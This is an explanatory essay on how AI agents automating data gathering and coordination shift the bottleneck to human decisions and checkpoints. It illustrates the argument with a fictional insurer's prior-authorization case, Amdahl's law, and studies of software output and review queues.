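# Which decisions should stay with people when AI automates data gathering and coordination

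## The steps of a decision and who carries them out

Making the final choice, such as whether to grant a loan or operate on a patient, is often a small part of the work in a decision. Someone first has to find the facts and make sense of them, people have to coordinate schedules and share files, and afterwards someone has to act on the choice. Computers have done parts of this work for decades, but AI agents now do much more of it. These are programs, usually running on a language model, that can search files, operate other software and send messages over many steps without a new instruction for each. An agent that has done everything up to the choice could often make the choice too, and organisations have to decide whether it should.

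### Four stages, and the work that connects them

A standard model from engineering psychology divides a decision into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) introduced these stages to provide an objective basis for choosing which functions of a system to automate, and how far. In a hospital, for example, a monitor picks up a patient's abnormal symptoms, a program combines them into a diagnosis, the same program or another recommends a treatment, and an infusion pump delivers the drug.

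A machine can take over any of these stages without taking over the others. A doctor can choose the treatment after a fully automatic diagnosis, or make the diagnosis and let software choose the treatment. Each stage can also be automated to different degrees. To select an action, a system with little automation shows a person several options, a more automated one picks an option and acts on it unless the person objects, and a fully automated one acts without human input.

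Preparation covers the first two stages, gathering and analysing the information for a decision. In these stages, the machine's output describes a situation. From the third stage on, the output is a proposal about what to do, and experiments on automation suggest that machine failures do more damage once automation extends to this stage.

In an office, different people usually carry out the four stages of a decision, which adds the work of coordinating them. Malone and Crowston, in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, describe coordination as managing the dependencies among activities, such as when one task needs the output of another or two tasks need the same person at the same time. In practice, that means scheduling, messages, handoffs and approvals. A rough test of whether a task is coordination is whether it would disappear if one person did the whole job. That person would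 still have to read a patient's file, but wouldn't have to chase a colleague for it.

AI agents already gather data and coordinate work, though unevenly. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) covers 1.2 million sessions of the company's office agent, sampled in May 2026. The largest category was business operations, such as pulling scattered updates into one report or reconciling spreadsheets, at 33.4%, followed by drafting documents and slides at 16.4%. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July survey of 1,106 American workers. Of those who analyse data, 46% used AI for it, but AI rarely did most or all of a task.

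Preparation seems to be shrinking faster than coordination. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they spend less time searching and writing since they started using AI at work, while most reported no change in collaboration. These are workers' own impressions, and the savings are uneven. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) found that 9% of American workers say AI saves them eight hours a week or more, and that this group accounts for over half of all hours saved.

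### Prediction and judgement

The choice itself involves both prediction and judgement. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) illustrates the difference with a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment that may be fraudulent. Prediction means estimating the unknown fact, here the chance of fraud. Judgement means working out how good or bad each outcome would be, here what the bank would lose by approving a fraudulent payment or refusing an honest customer.

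In their notation, the decision maker picks the action x with the highest expected value of u(x, θ), where θ is the true state of affairs and u is the payoff from taking that action in that state. A prediction narrows down θ. Agrawal and his co-authors drop the textbook assumption that u is given, because someone has to work it out, which takes time and effort.

The same prediction can call for different actions, depending on how much the bank thinks it costs to refuse an honest customer. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the bank earns $2 on a genuine payment it approves, loses $100 on a fraud it approves, and loses nothing when it refuses a fraud. If its software estimates a 5% chance of fraud, approving the payment loses $3.10 on average (0.95 × $2 − 0.05 × $100 = −$3.10). If the bank puts the cost of refusing an honest customer at $5, in phone calls and lost goodwill, refusing loses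 $4.75 on average, so the bank should approve. If it puts that cost at $1, refusing loses only 95 cents on average, so it should refuse.

If the software could have shown for certain whether the payment was genuine or fraudulent, the disagreement over the honest customer would not have affected the decision, because everyone approves a payment they know to be genuine and refuses one they know to be fraudulent. Judgement affects the choice when the facts remain uncertain, or when people know the facts but disagree about the value of an outcome.

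The person who makes the prediction need not supply the judgement. Agrawal and colleagues describe a program that reads a scan and gives a mass in the liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Someone still has to decide how much a biopsy or doing nothing would be worth in each case. They leave open whether the radiologist is the best person to make that judgement, or whether someone later in the process should.

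They also assume that only people can do judgement, reasoning that an AI has no way to work out human values. That was a reasonable simplification in 2019, but it is harder to defend now. An agent that rebooks a traveller onto a cheaper flight with a longer stopover is trading money against time, whether or not it does so well. It is therefore safer to treat judgement as the work of assessing how good or bad each possible outcome would be and choosing accordingly, without assuming who does it.

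### One request to an insurer

A single fictional case will serve throughout. A health insurer receives requests from doctors to pay for treatment before the treatment takes place, a procedure that American insurers call prior authorization. A surgeon's office asks the insurer to cover an operation on a patient's back. An employee of the insurer spends 60 minutes on the request:

| Work on one request | Kind of work | Minutes |
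|---|---|---|
| Collecting the patient's records | Preparation | 35 |
| Calls and scheduling | Coordination | 15 |
| Approving or refusing | Decision | 10 |

The numbers are invented, and real requests vary widely. In this example, as in many office decisions, making the choice takes a sixth of the time and the surrounding work takes the rest. Acting on the answer, by sending a letter and releasing a payment, takes no staff time here.

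A choice requires both a prediction and a judgement, and the employee makes both in those ten minutes. The employee predicts whether this patient would recover as well with physiotherapy as with an operation. The employee must also judge how much worse it is to refuse an operation the patient needed than to pay for one that did no good, which no amount of records will settle.

KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from an American health policy research group, describes a growing use of AI in this kind of review. *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reports that insurers refused between 2% and 25% of requests in 2025, depending on the insurer. Insurers may receive different mixes of requests, so this range alone does not show that any of them is too strict or too lenient.

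### Three ways to divide the work

The insurer could bring AI into this process in three ways.

In the first arrangement, AI prepares the request and a person decides it. An agent fetches the records, asks the surgeon's office for a missing scan and writes a summary. The employee reads the summary, opens the records where something looks odd, and approves or refuses the request. Nothing reaches the patient until the employee has acted. Each request therefore has a checkpoint, where work stops until a person has reviewed or decided something.

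In the second, the AI agent decides and an employee reviews. The employee either checks the answer before it goes out or looks over finished cases and reverses the bad decisions. Checking beforehand can prevent a wrong refusal, which could otherwise leave the patient without the operation for weeks before the employee reverses it.

In the third arrangement, AI decides alone. The agent answers the surgeon's office and no employee sees the request. People still influence the result, because somebody wrote the instructions or set the threshold. If the insurer tells the system to refuse any operation with less than a 30% chance of helping, it has already weighed wasted money against untreated pain for every future patient. People make that judgement when they set the rule rather than in each case, so they have no particular patient in mind.

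*The Delegation Divide* (2026) gives some indication of how much office work could run in this third way today. For this index, language models rated how far an agent could take the tasks of many occupations. The ratings suggest that agents could do substantial parts of many tasks but finish very few without a human step. The exceptions are mostly in clerical jobs such as data entry and proof-reading, where the work is digital, has a clear goal, and ends with someone else accepting the result. The ratings are models' opinions about agents rather than results from trials of agents, so they are a rough guide at best.

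Many people also say they want to make the final decision. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults with experience of AI about nine tasks each, from a set of 45 that an agent might do for them. In their own words, respondents often favoured letting the agent do much of the work while people kept oversight or final authority. They were more willing to delegate travel and communication than matters of physical or mental health. These answers show what people find acceptable but are weak evidence about whether the resulting decisions are better.

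In practice, the difference between the first two arrangements depends on what the employee does with those ten minutes. If the agent's summary ends with a recommendation and the employee signs it after a glance, the agent has in effect made the decision, though the employee is nominally responsible for it. This may happen often. In the survey by Epoch AI, workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, which could be because the outputs were good or because workers checked them lightly.

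### What makes a decision consequential

People don't need to check every decision an AI agent makes. If an agent schedules a phone call for the wrong day, someone can move the call. A consequential decision is one where an error does someone serious or hard-to-reverse harm.

One thing that makes a decision consequential is how much harm a mistake would do. Wrongly refusing a single physiotherapy session leaves the patient with some discomfort or a modest bill, while wrongly refusing a cancer drug may lead to the patient's death. Small harms can also add up. An insurer that wrongly refuses 100,000 physiotherapy sessions has done a great deal of harm, even though no single refusal would count as consequential. In that case, the consequential decision was choosing the rule that produced the refusals.

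A fairly small harm that nobody can undo may deserve more care than a larger one that someone can correct the next day. The insurer can sometimes recover a payment it should not have made, and a patient can appeal against a refusal. But a successful appeal restores only the money or the permission, which does little to help if a tumour has grown in the meantime.

Who bears the loss from an error also matters. The insurer loses its own money when it wrongly approves an operation, and will notice, but most of the loss from a wrong refusal falls on the patient, who had no say in how the insurer divided the work between its staff and its software. An organisation that tunes a system to its own costs will tend to give too little weight to errors that mainly harm other people, even if no one intends harm.

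Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, is testing AI to approve several services in advance, a process called prior authorization. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that federal officials defend prior authorization as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients call the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape. Their complaints show a split that is common in decisions about other people, in which the programme gets the savings while patients and their doctors face the delays, but they cannot show how often the system gets a case wrong.

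The same request can therefore have much more serious consequences if it is wrongly refused than if it is wrongly approved. If the insurer wrongly pays for the back operation, it loses some money, and the patient has had surgery that a surgeon recommended, with its risks. If it wrongly refuses, the patient stays in pain, and the insurer may never learn of its mistake.

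## Where the gains from faster preparation stop

If AI did all the preparation and coordination on an insurance request instantly, the insurer's employee could handle six times as many requests. A better AI could not raise that figure, because the employee would still spend ten minutes on each request. The same kind of limit applies wherever AI speeds up the work around a decision but a person still decides at the old pace.

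### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Suppose AI makes a share s of the working time k times faster and leaves the rest alone. A job that used to take one hour now takes (1 − s) + s/k hours, so in the same time the worker gets through

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times as many jobs. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

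For the insurer, s is 50/60. If AI does those 50 minutes of work ten times faster, they shrink to five, a request takes 15 minutes instead of 60, and the employee handles 32 requests in an eight-hour day instead of eight. Making the AI another ten times faster cuts the five minutes to half a minute, but raises the overall gain only from 4 times to 5.7 times.

| Change | Minutes per request | Requests handled, compared with before |
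|---|---|---|
| Preparation and coordination ten times faster | 15 | 4 times |
| The same, plus five minutes checking AI drafts | 20 | 3 times |
| The same without the checking, and the decision takes five minutes | 10 | 6 times |
| Preparation and coordination instant | 10 | 6 times |
| Preparation instant, coordination unchanged | 25 | 2.4 times |

AI saves 45 minutes, but adding five minutes of checking cuts the gain from fourfold to threefold. These figures count only working minutes, and a checkpoint has other drawbacks, such as waiting. Once preparation is ten times faster, halving the decision time saves as much time as making preparation instant. If AI speeds up preparation but not coordination, as Gallup's respondents suggest has happened so far, the insurer gets less than half of the sixfold gain.

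### Weak links

The employee in this example does every step, so they can use the time saved on records to start the next request sooner. Many offices divide the steps among different people, and in those offices the time saved can disappear.

Suppose the insurer has six employees. Five prepare and coordinate requests, getting six ready each hour, and the sixth decides those six. With AI, the five could get 60 ready each hour, but the sixth would still decide only six. The office reaches the fourfold gain only if most of the five start deciding requests as well. The decision is the weak link here, meaning the slowest or poorest step, which limits the output of the whole process.

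Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, which means that plenty of one helps only a little without more of the other. In the six-person office σ is zero, because no number of prepared files can replace a missing decision.

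Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, use this elasticity to calculate how much of a gain at one step reaches the next. If the earlier step delivers A times as much, and people put the same effort into the next step as before, the output of that next step grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ (theta) is how strongly the step's output responds to its input. If θ is 0.5, then 1% more input produces about 0.5% more output. When σ is one half, ρ is −1 and the expression becomes the speed-up formula, with θ in place of s and A in place of k. The insurer's arithmetic is therefore one case of a more general rule, and some other cases limit the gains more.

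If the inputs are complements, even an unlimited supply from the earlier step raises output only by a factor of (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)). That ceiling depends heavily on σ, as these figures from Demirer and colleagues show for θ = 0.5:

| Elasticity σ | Largest possible rise in output |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 700% |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The argument also applies to a whole economy. Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example from Jones and Tonetti in which AI becomes infinitely productive at making software. Software is about 2% of GDP, so with σ at one half, GDP rises by only about 2%. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers already invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

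### Writing code and releasing software

Software is a good place to look for weak links because each step leaves a dated record. Developers write lines of code in files and save related changes together as a "commit". They open a "pull request" to ask colleagues to review the changes and accept them into the project. Eventually somebody packages the project as a release that other people can install.

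Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They combined public activity with Microsoft's confidential records of who used its coding tools. The tools fall into three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code while the developer watches; and agents that complete a task on their own and submit a pull request.

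Developers often adopt a tool at the start of a busy period, which would make any tool appear to raise output. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active one year earlier. They went back a year because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. They then compared how far each developer's weekly output moved from its average over the 11 weeks before adoption. The main results come from weeks 21 to 30, after the initial experimenting had died down.

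| Gain from adopting | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Agents working alongside the developer | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Agents working alone | 658% | 34% | 72% | 14% | no estimate |

For all three generations together, Demirer and colleagues put the gain at 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases. These figures slightly exaggerate the drop from commits to releases, because agents working alone can add commits but cannot publish a release. Without those agents, the gain in commits is about 140%, still several times the gain in releases.

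The figures for commits look reliable. When the researchers applied the same method to a paid GitHub subscription with no AI in it, they found no lasting gain, and for Docker, a tool for packaging software, they found a 23% gain. Busy periods therefore can't explain most of the 109% gain. The figure for releases is less reliable because most developers had published nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption and were left out of that comparison. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, released 29% more, while the estimates for GitHub's and OpenAI's agents were close to zero.

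Wordier AI code probably explains some of the fall in gains from lines to commits, since it inflates the line count. Wordiness does not explain the fall from commits to releases, and the same decline appears with autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from the autocomplete figures alone. Autocomplete helps only with writing lines, so any later gain must have passed through the steps in between. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes code and human effort strong complements. With these values, the formula predicts a 9% gain in releases from the 228% gain in lines, and still only about 9% from an infinite supply of code. The researchers call the estimate suggestive because their model is highly simplified and assumes the same two values at every step.

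Agents did better than this calculation would predict. If agents working alongside developers had helped only with writing lines of code, the gains in files, commits and pull requests would have been about a third of what the researchers observed. Agents working alone raised pull requests by more than they raised commits, apparently because they open pull requests themselves. AI is moving into later steps, which leaves fewer human steps to limit the gains.

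More software also reached the app stores. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled from their 2023 level. But people did not use more of it. Total ratings or downloads in the first three months after launch stayed flat or fell for each month's new iPhone apps, Android apps and Chrome extensions. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

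The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more attention to give them, and Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which. If customers' attention is the limit, changing how apps are produced would not remove it. An insurer has a similar limit because doctors send it only so many requests. Once it can handle all of them, working faster saves staff time or shortens the patient's wait but doesn't produce more decisions.

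The researchers measured quality only indirectly, and their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. They also warn that software is AI's most advanced application, so the numbers may not apply to other fields. The developers in the study adopted agents in 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are today.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses internal data from 718 companies to compare those that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted late or never. In the August version, agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The number of finished tasks did not rise significantly, and the estimates ruled out a gain above 12%. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent more code back for revision. Tasks did not seem to get bigger, so a change in what companies counted as a task is unlikely to explain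 the result.

### How freed time can improve the decision

The human step can be an obstacle, but Gans and Goldfarb (2026) argue in *O-Ring Automation* that it can also become more valuable when AI takes over the work around it. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In their model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so a bad result in one task lowers the value of all the others. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, and when a machine takes over one of them, the worker has more time for the rest.

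Suppose, for example, that the insurer's employee has a 90% chance of collecting the right records, a 90% chance of getting the coordination right and an 80% chance of deciding correctly. All three go well in 65% of requests (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8). AI then takes over the first two tasks and does them as well as the employee did. With more time to think, the employee gets 95% of decisions right, and all three tasks go well in 77% of requests (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95).

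Better preparation also makes careful decisions more valuable. When there is an 81% chance that the other two tasks both succeed, raising the decision's success rate by one percentage point raises the overall success rate by 0.81 points. If AI brings each of those tasks to 99%, the same improvement in the decision adds 0.98 points.

However, any freed time the employee spends on longer decisions can't go to handling more requests. With preparation and coordination ten times faster, an employee who still takes 10 minutes to decide handles four times as many requests. One who takes 20 minutes handles 2.4 times as many and presumably decides them better. The insurer has to choose between these, and the shorter decisions will usually cost it less, because patients bear most of the loss from a wrong refusal.

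Gans and Goldfarb also conclude that, because the tasks depend on one another, automating one changes how much the firm would gain from automating the next. A firm may therefore change little for years and then hand over several tasks at once, even if AI improves smoothly. The insurer could hand the decision to the AI at the same time as the records and the phone calls, without anyone having considered it separately.

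The model also implies that workers' income can rise under partial automation. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. By the speed-up formula, these workers could become up to ten times as productive. Gans expects them to benefit if the remaining tasks determine the quality of the service and customers want more of the service. Otherwise, the firm may employ fewer people.

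Whether the remaining work becomes more valuable also depends on how much skill it takes. Autor and Thompson, in *Expertise*, compare two American occupations that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost their routine bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Their average real wage rose from about $13 to $18 an hour, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks and kept the counting and stocking. Their average real wage fell from about $14 to $12 an hour, and their number nearly tripled. An insurance employee who weighs difficult cases would resemble the accounting clerks, while one who clicks "approve" under an AI's recommendation would be closer to the inventory clerks.

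All of this assumes that some task stays with a person. Gans cautions that once a firm could credibly automate everything, the effect on wages becomes harder to predict, because the worker's contribution may be worth more while the firm has less need to pay for it. Autor describes the extreme case, in which machines can do every task, people are no longer a bottleneck, and an hour of their work is worth only as much as the computing it saves.

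### Removing the person

The ceiling exists only while a person performs the last step and takes a fixed time over it. Letting AI decide removes the ceiling, and the gain from this grows as the rest of the process speeds up. Before AI, removing the ten-minute decision would have cut a request from 60 minutes to 50 and let the employee handle 20% more requests. Once preparation and coordination take five minutes, removing it cuts a request from 15 minutes to five and lets the employee handle three times as many. The employee's judgement may be as useful as before, but the insurer now gives up far more output by keeping it.

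The models do not show whether the insurer should take that gain. Demirer and colleagues assume that AI output is worthless until a person has reviewed it, so output can grow only as fast as people can review it. For full automation, they assume instead that the output needs no review. Whether that is true of a given decision depends on errors, which the speed-up formula leaves out. Human review doesn't always help, and in at least one trial reviewers made the work of strong models worse.

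Handing only some decisions to AI also saves less time than it seems to. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating internal reviews in companies, points out that success on routine cases does not show whether the remaining cases take more work than average. Suppose that 80% of the insurer's requests take five minutes to decide and the other 20% take 30, for the average of ten minutes. If AI decides all the easy ones, it makes 80% of the decisions but saves only 40% of the deciding time.

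The other way to raise the limit on these gains is to keep the person and make the last step faster. Software companies are trying this with AI that reviews code, but evidence from late 2026 suggests it has not yet worked. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes Chen and Stratton's November update, with data up to August. In the update, agents raised lines of code by 44% and finished tasks by 13.7%, a borderline result but higher than the August version had allowed for. The time from submitting a pull request to its approval grew by 56%. About 79% of the companies had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

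Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Developers said AI made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it had as much trouble keeping up as those who did not. More pull requests were arriving, some from authors who had not read their own code. The survey shows only an association, and developers with the longest queues may be the most likely to try an AI reviewer.

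Companies have responded partly by moving people to the slow step. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on writing code fell by 23% and labour on review rose by 43%. The six-person office needed the same shift, and Demirer recommends something similar in an interview with Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* The shift has limits, though, because in 83% of reviews the reviewer already knew the code, and a company can't quickly hire people with that knowledge.

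Woodruff had expected most teams to start approving code without really reading it, but withdrew that claim after seeing these results. Reviewers were taking longer and commenting more, and bug reports did not rise significantly. People at these companies, at least, seem to have resisted the pressure to approve work without checking it. But Woodruff suspects that firms that pay to analyse their own engineering are more disciplined than most, and bug reports may miss serious failures.

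The pressure to review code faster is likely to grow. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises by 58% by 2031 if review stays at its present speed, and by 341% if review speeds up as much as coding. A company could pursue the larger increase by making smaller changes and writing better tests, which help reviewers understand the code sooner. It could also let more changes through automatically or set reviewers a target for approval times. Woodruff worries that managers would see the same fall in approval time whichever approach the company took.

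Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring its risks sooner, because damage to a single link can do great harm. Jones is thinking of an attacker who uses AI against the financial system or a virology laboratory, but a careless approval can also spoil everything that depends on it. If the insurer's employee spent one minute on each decision instead of ten, the office would handle ten times as many requests as it did before AI. Its managers could not tell from the time saved how many patients it had wrongly refused.

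## What coordination and human checkpoints cost

An insurer can speed up decisions by shortening human checks or by making fewer of them. For example, an AI agent that collects a patient's records and then summarises them could wait for approval after each step or only at the end. Each checkpoint and each handoff between people takes staff time, so firms have a reason to let AI run several steps without stopping.

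### One check for several steps

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model how a firm makes this choice. They treat production as a fixed sequence of steps, and the firm can carry out each step in one of three ways. In a manual step, a person works without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person reviews the result. In an automated step, AI does the work and passes the result to another AI step without human review.

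A chain is a series of AI steps in which a person checks only the final output. In one example from the paper, a data scientist defines a business question, AI fetches the data, analyses it and drafts a report, and the data scientist reviews only the report before presenting the findings.

If the final output is wrong, AI has to repeat the whole chain. Suppose each attempt takes t minutes of a person's time for instructions and checking, and AI gets the steps right with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₙ. An attempt succeeds only if every step does, so the expected staff time is

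t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

A longer chain needs no extra checking per attempt, but it fails more often.

Suppose a task has two steps, AI gets each step right with probability p, and each check takes an employee 10 minutes. If the employee checks after each step, AI needs an average of 1/p attempts per step, so checking takes an average of 20/p minutes. If the employee checks only at the end, both steps must succeed in the same attempt, which has probability p², so checking takes an average of 10/p² minutes. Checking only at the end takes less time whenever p is above one half. At p = 0.9, it takes 12.3 minutes, compared with 22.2 when checking after each step.

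### Why a firm may automate a step that a person does better

Suppose the insurer's process has three steps before the decision: fetching the records, finding the coverage rule that applies, and writing a summary. AI gets each step right 90% of the time, and a check still takes 10 minutes. An employee can find the rule in 8 minutes. Having AI find it and checking the answer takes 11.1 minutes on average (10/0.9), so if we consider this step alone, the employee should do it.

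But if the employee finds the rule, the chain splits in two. The employee has to check the records (11.1 minutes), find the rule (8 minutes) and check the summary (11.1 minutes), which takes 30.2 minutes in all. If AI does all three steps and the employee checks once, the expected time is 13.7 minutes (10/0.9³). Finding the rule faster would not close this gap, because the two checks alone take 22.2 minutes. The insurer would save time by automating the middle step even if AI got it right only half the time.

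Demirer and colleagues show that chaining can overturn economists' usual expectation that each piece of work goes to whoever has the comparative advantage in it. This happens because a person in the middle of a chain adds a checkpoint as well as their own working time. By the same reasoning, a firm might hand AI a decision that falls between two automated steps because stopping for a person is expensive, even though the person decides better.

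The order of the steps therefore matters too. In another of their examples, each step takes 5 minutes by hand or 1 minute to manage with AI. AI always succeeds at half the steps, but succeeds at the other half only one time in ten. If easy and hard steps alternate in a ten-step job, the worker does the five hard steps by hand and checks AI's work after each easy one, which takes 30 minutes. If the easy steps come together, one check covers them all and the job takes 26 minutes.

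Longer chains also become worthwhile quite suddenly. Demirer and colleagues describe a process with a short, highly skilled step followed by a long, simple one. As AI's success rate on a task of standard difficulty rises from 25% to 77%, the cost falls slowly from 18 to 12.5 units. Above 77%, it is cheaper for the firm to chain both steps under one less skilled worker, and the cost falls towards 2 units. The firm then no longer employs anyone who could do the skilled step themselves. This is harmless if every mistake shows up in the final output, as Demirer and colleagues assume, but otherwise the remaining worker may be unable to recognise a mistake.

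The researchers tested three predictions on about 18,000 tasks in 872 American occupations. They used Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude to see which tasks people did with AI, and they used a language model to put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order.

- AI tasks should come in runs. The average run was 1.45 tasks long, which is short, but clearly longer than in 1,000 random reshufflings of the same tasks.
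- Occupations whose AI-suitable tasks are scattered should use AI less. The researchers measured scatter by merging neighbouring AI-suitable tasks and dividing the number of tasks left by the original number. An occupation scoring 0.1 higher did 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points fewer of its tasks with AI, given the same share of suitable tasks. Under a stricter definition of "suitable", they found no clear effect.
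- A task should be likelier to go to AI if its neighbours do. Having AI do the task immediately before or after raised the chance by 12 points in the simplest comparison, and by 4 to 6 points within the same family of occupations or the same type of activity. In those closer comparisons, tasks two places away made no difference.

These results fit the model but don't show that firms were trying to save on checking. Neighbouring tasks are often similar, so a worker who uses AI to draft a report may find it handy for the covering letter too. The comparison within types of activity removes some of this problem. The data also cover only Claude, and the order of the tasks is a language model's guess, although ten other prompts gave similar results.

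### When the checker misses errors

The model assumes that the person at the end catches every failure. If that person misses some, a single final check saves time but lets more errors through, and whether to add another checkpoint depends on how serious those errors are.

In the earlier two-step version, AI fetches the records and then writes a summary, getting each right 90% of the time. Suppose, using invented figures, that an employee who checks a step straight away misses 20% of its errors, while one who sees only the finished summary misses 60% of the errors in the records. A missing scan is easier to notice in a list of files than in a fluent page of text. Reviewers also miss errors for other reasons, including habit and trust in the machine.

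When the employee checks after each step, they accept the 90 of every 100 attempts at fetching the records that are correct, along with 2 of the 10 that are wrong. So 90 of the 92 accepted attempts are correct. The same rates apply to the summary, so the chance that both steps are correct is (90/92)², or 95.7%, and about 4.3% of accepted summaries contain an error.

Both steps are right in 81 of every 100 attempts. The records are wrong in 10, and an employee who makes only a final check accepts 6 of those. The records are right but the summary is wrong in 9, and the employee accepts 1.8 of those. In total, 88.8 attempts pass, and 7.8 of them (8.8%) contain an error.

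Accepting some wrong work also means fewer repeats, so checking takes slightly less time than before. Two checks take 20/0.92 = 21.7 minutes, and one takes 10/0.888 = 11.3 minutes.

| For 1,000 accepted summaries | Check after each step | One final check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours spent checking | 362 | 188 |
| Summaries with an error | 43 | 88 |

The extra checkpoint takes about 175 hours of staff time and prevents about 45 wrong acceptances, or 3.9 hours for each one prevented. It saves time overall if a wrong acceptance would take up more than about four hours of staff time.

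This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the final check missed only 20% of errors in the records, as an immediate check does, the extra checkpoint would prevent very few errors and take about 92 hours for each. An early checkpoint is therefore most useful where later work hides earlier mistakes. If the miss rates stayed at their original values but AI got each step right 99% of the time, the time per prevented error would rise to about 41 hours. A firm that keeps its checkpoints as AI improves spends more time on each mistake it prevents, so it will want to remove them first where mistakes do the least harm.

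Four hours of an employee's time is little compared with the harm done when an insurer wrongly refuses an operation, but not every faulty summary leads to a wrong decision. If one in ten does, the extra checkpoint takes about 39 hours of work for each wrong decision it prevents. That may still be worthwhile for a patient in pain, but perhaps not for an insurer that counts only its own costs.

The calculation also assumes that each new attempt gives the agent a fresh chance of success. If the agent can't read one hospital's scans, it will fail every time. An early check lets an employee take over before the agent does any work that depends on the missing scan.

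Checkpoints also make patients wait, which doesn't appear in the staff hours. Suppose the insurer's reviewers are busy 45% of the time with one final check per request and 87% with two. The average wait before a 10-minute check then rises from about 8 minutes to 66, and each request waits twice. These figures come from a standard queueing formula for a single reviewer, assuming that requests arrive at random and checks vary in length. Most of the delay occurs because reviewers have little spare time, so hiring another reviewer may shorten the wait more than removing a checkpoint.

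### Handoffs between people

Work also slows down when it passes from one person to another. In the model, a worker's wage depends on all the skills the job needs, and the firm pays that wage even for hours of easy work. Splitting a job in two avoids paying a skilled worker to do simple tasks, but the firm then pays for the time spent handing work over.

In an example from Demirer and colleagues, a simple step needs 2 units of skill and 4 hours, and a harder one needs 4 units and 2 hours. Handing work from one worker to another takes 5 hours. Two workers cost 2 × (4 + 5) + 4 × 2 = 26, while one worker who does both steps costs (2 + 4) × (4 + 2) = 36, so the firm hires two. If AI then cuts each step to 2 units of skill and 2 hours, one worker costs 16 and two cost 18, so the firm merges the jobs and no longer needs the handoff.

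AI can therefore reduce coordination by letting one person do work that used to need two. It could also make handoffs quicker by drafting messages and summarising earlier work. The researchers treat handoff time as fixed in their model, reasoning that the rest of a handoff depends on tacit and social knowledge that AI can't easily supply.

### Why email shrank and meetings did not

The best evidence on ordinary office coordination comes from an experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, document and meeting software. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm gave Copilot to about half of its participants, chosen at random, for six months, and Microsoft's software recorded how both groups spent their time.

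| Hours per week | Before | Change, everyone offered Copilot | Change, regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |

Regular users, those who used Copilot in at least half the weeks, cut their email time by 31% while replying to about as many conversations as before. Time in meetings did not fall, even though workers used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. The figures for regular users are estimates for people who used Copilot that often because the experiment gave them access, which avoids simply comparing keen users with reluctant ones.

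Dillon and colleagues consider two explanations. One is that AI makes meetings more useful, so people hold more of them or do more in them. In a companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had suggested that workers might respond to automatic summaries by moving brainstorming into live meetings, so any time saved would go into more meeting work.

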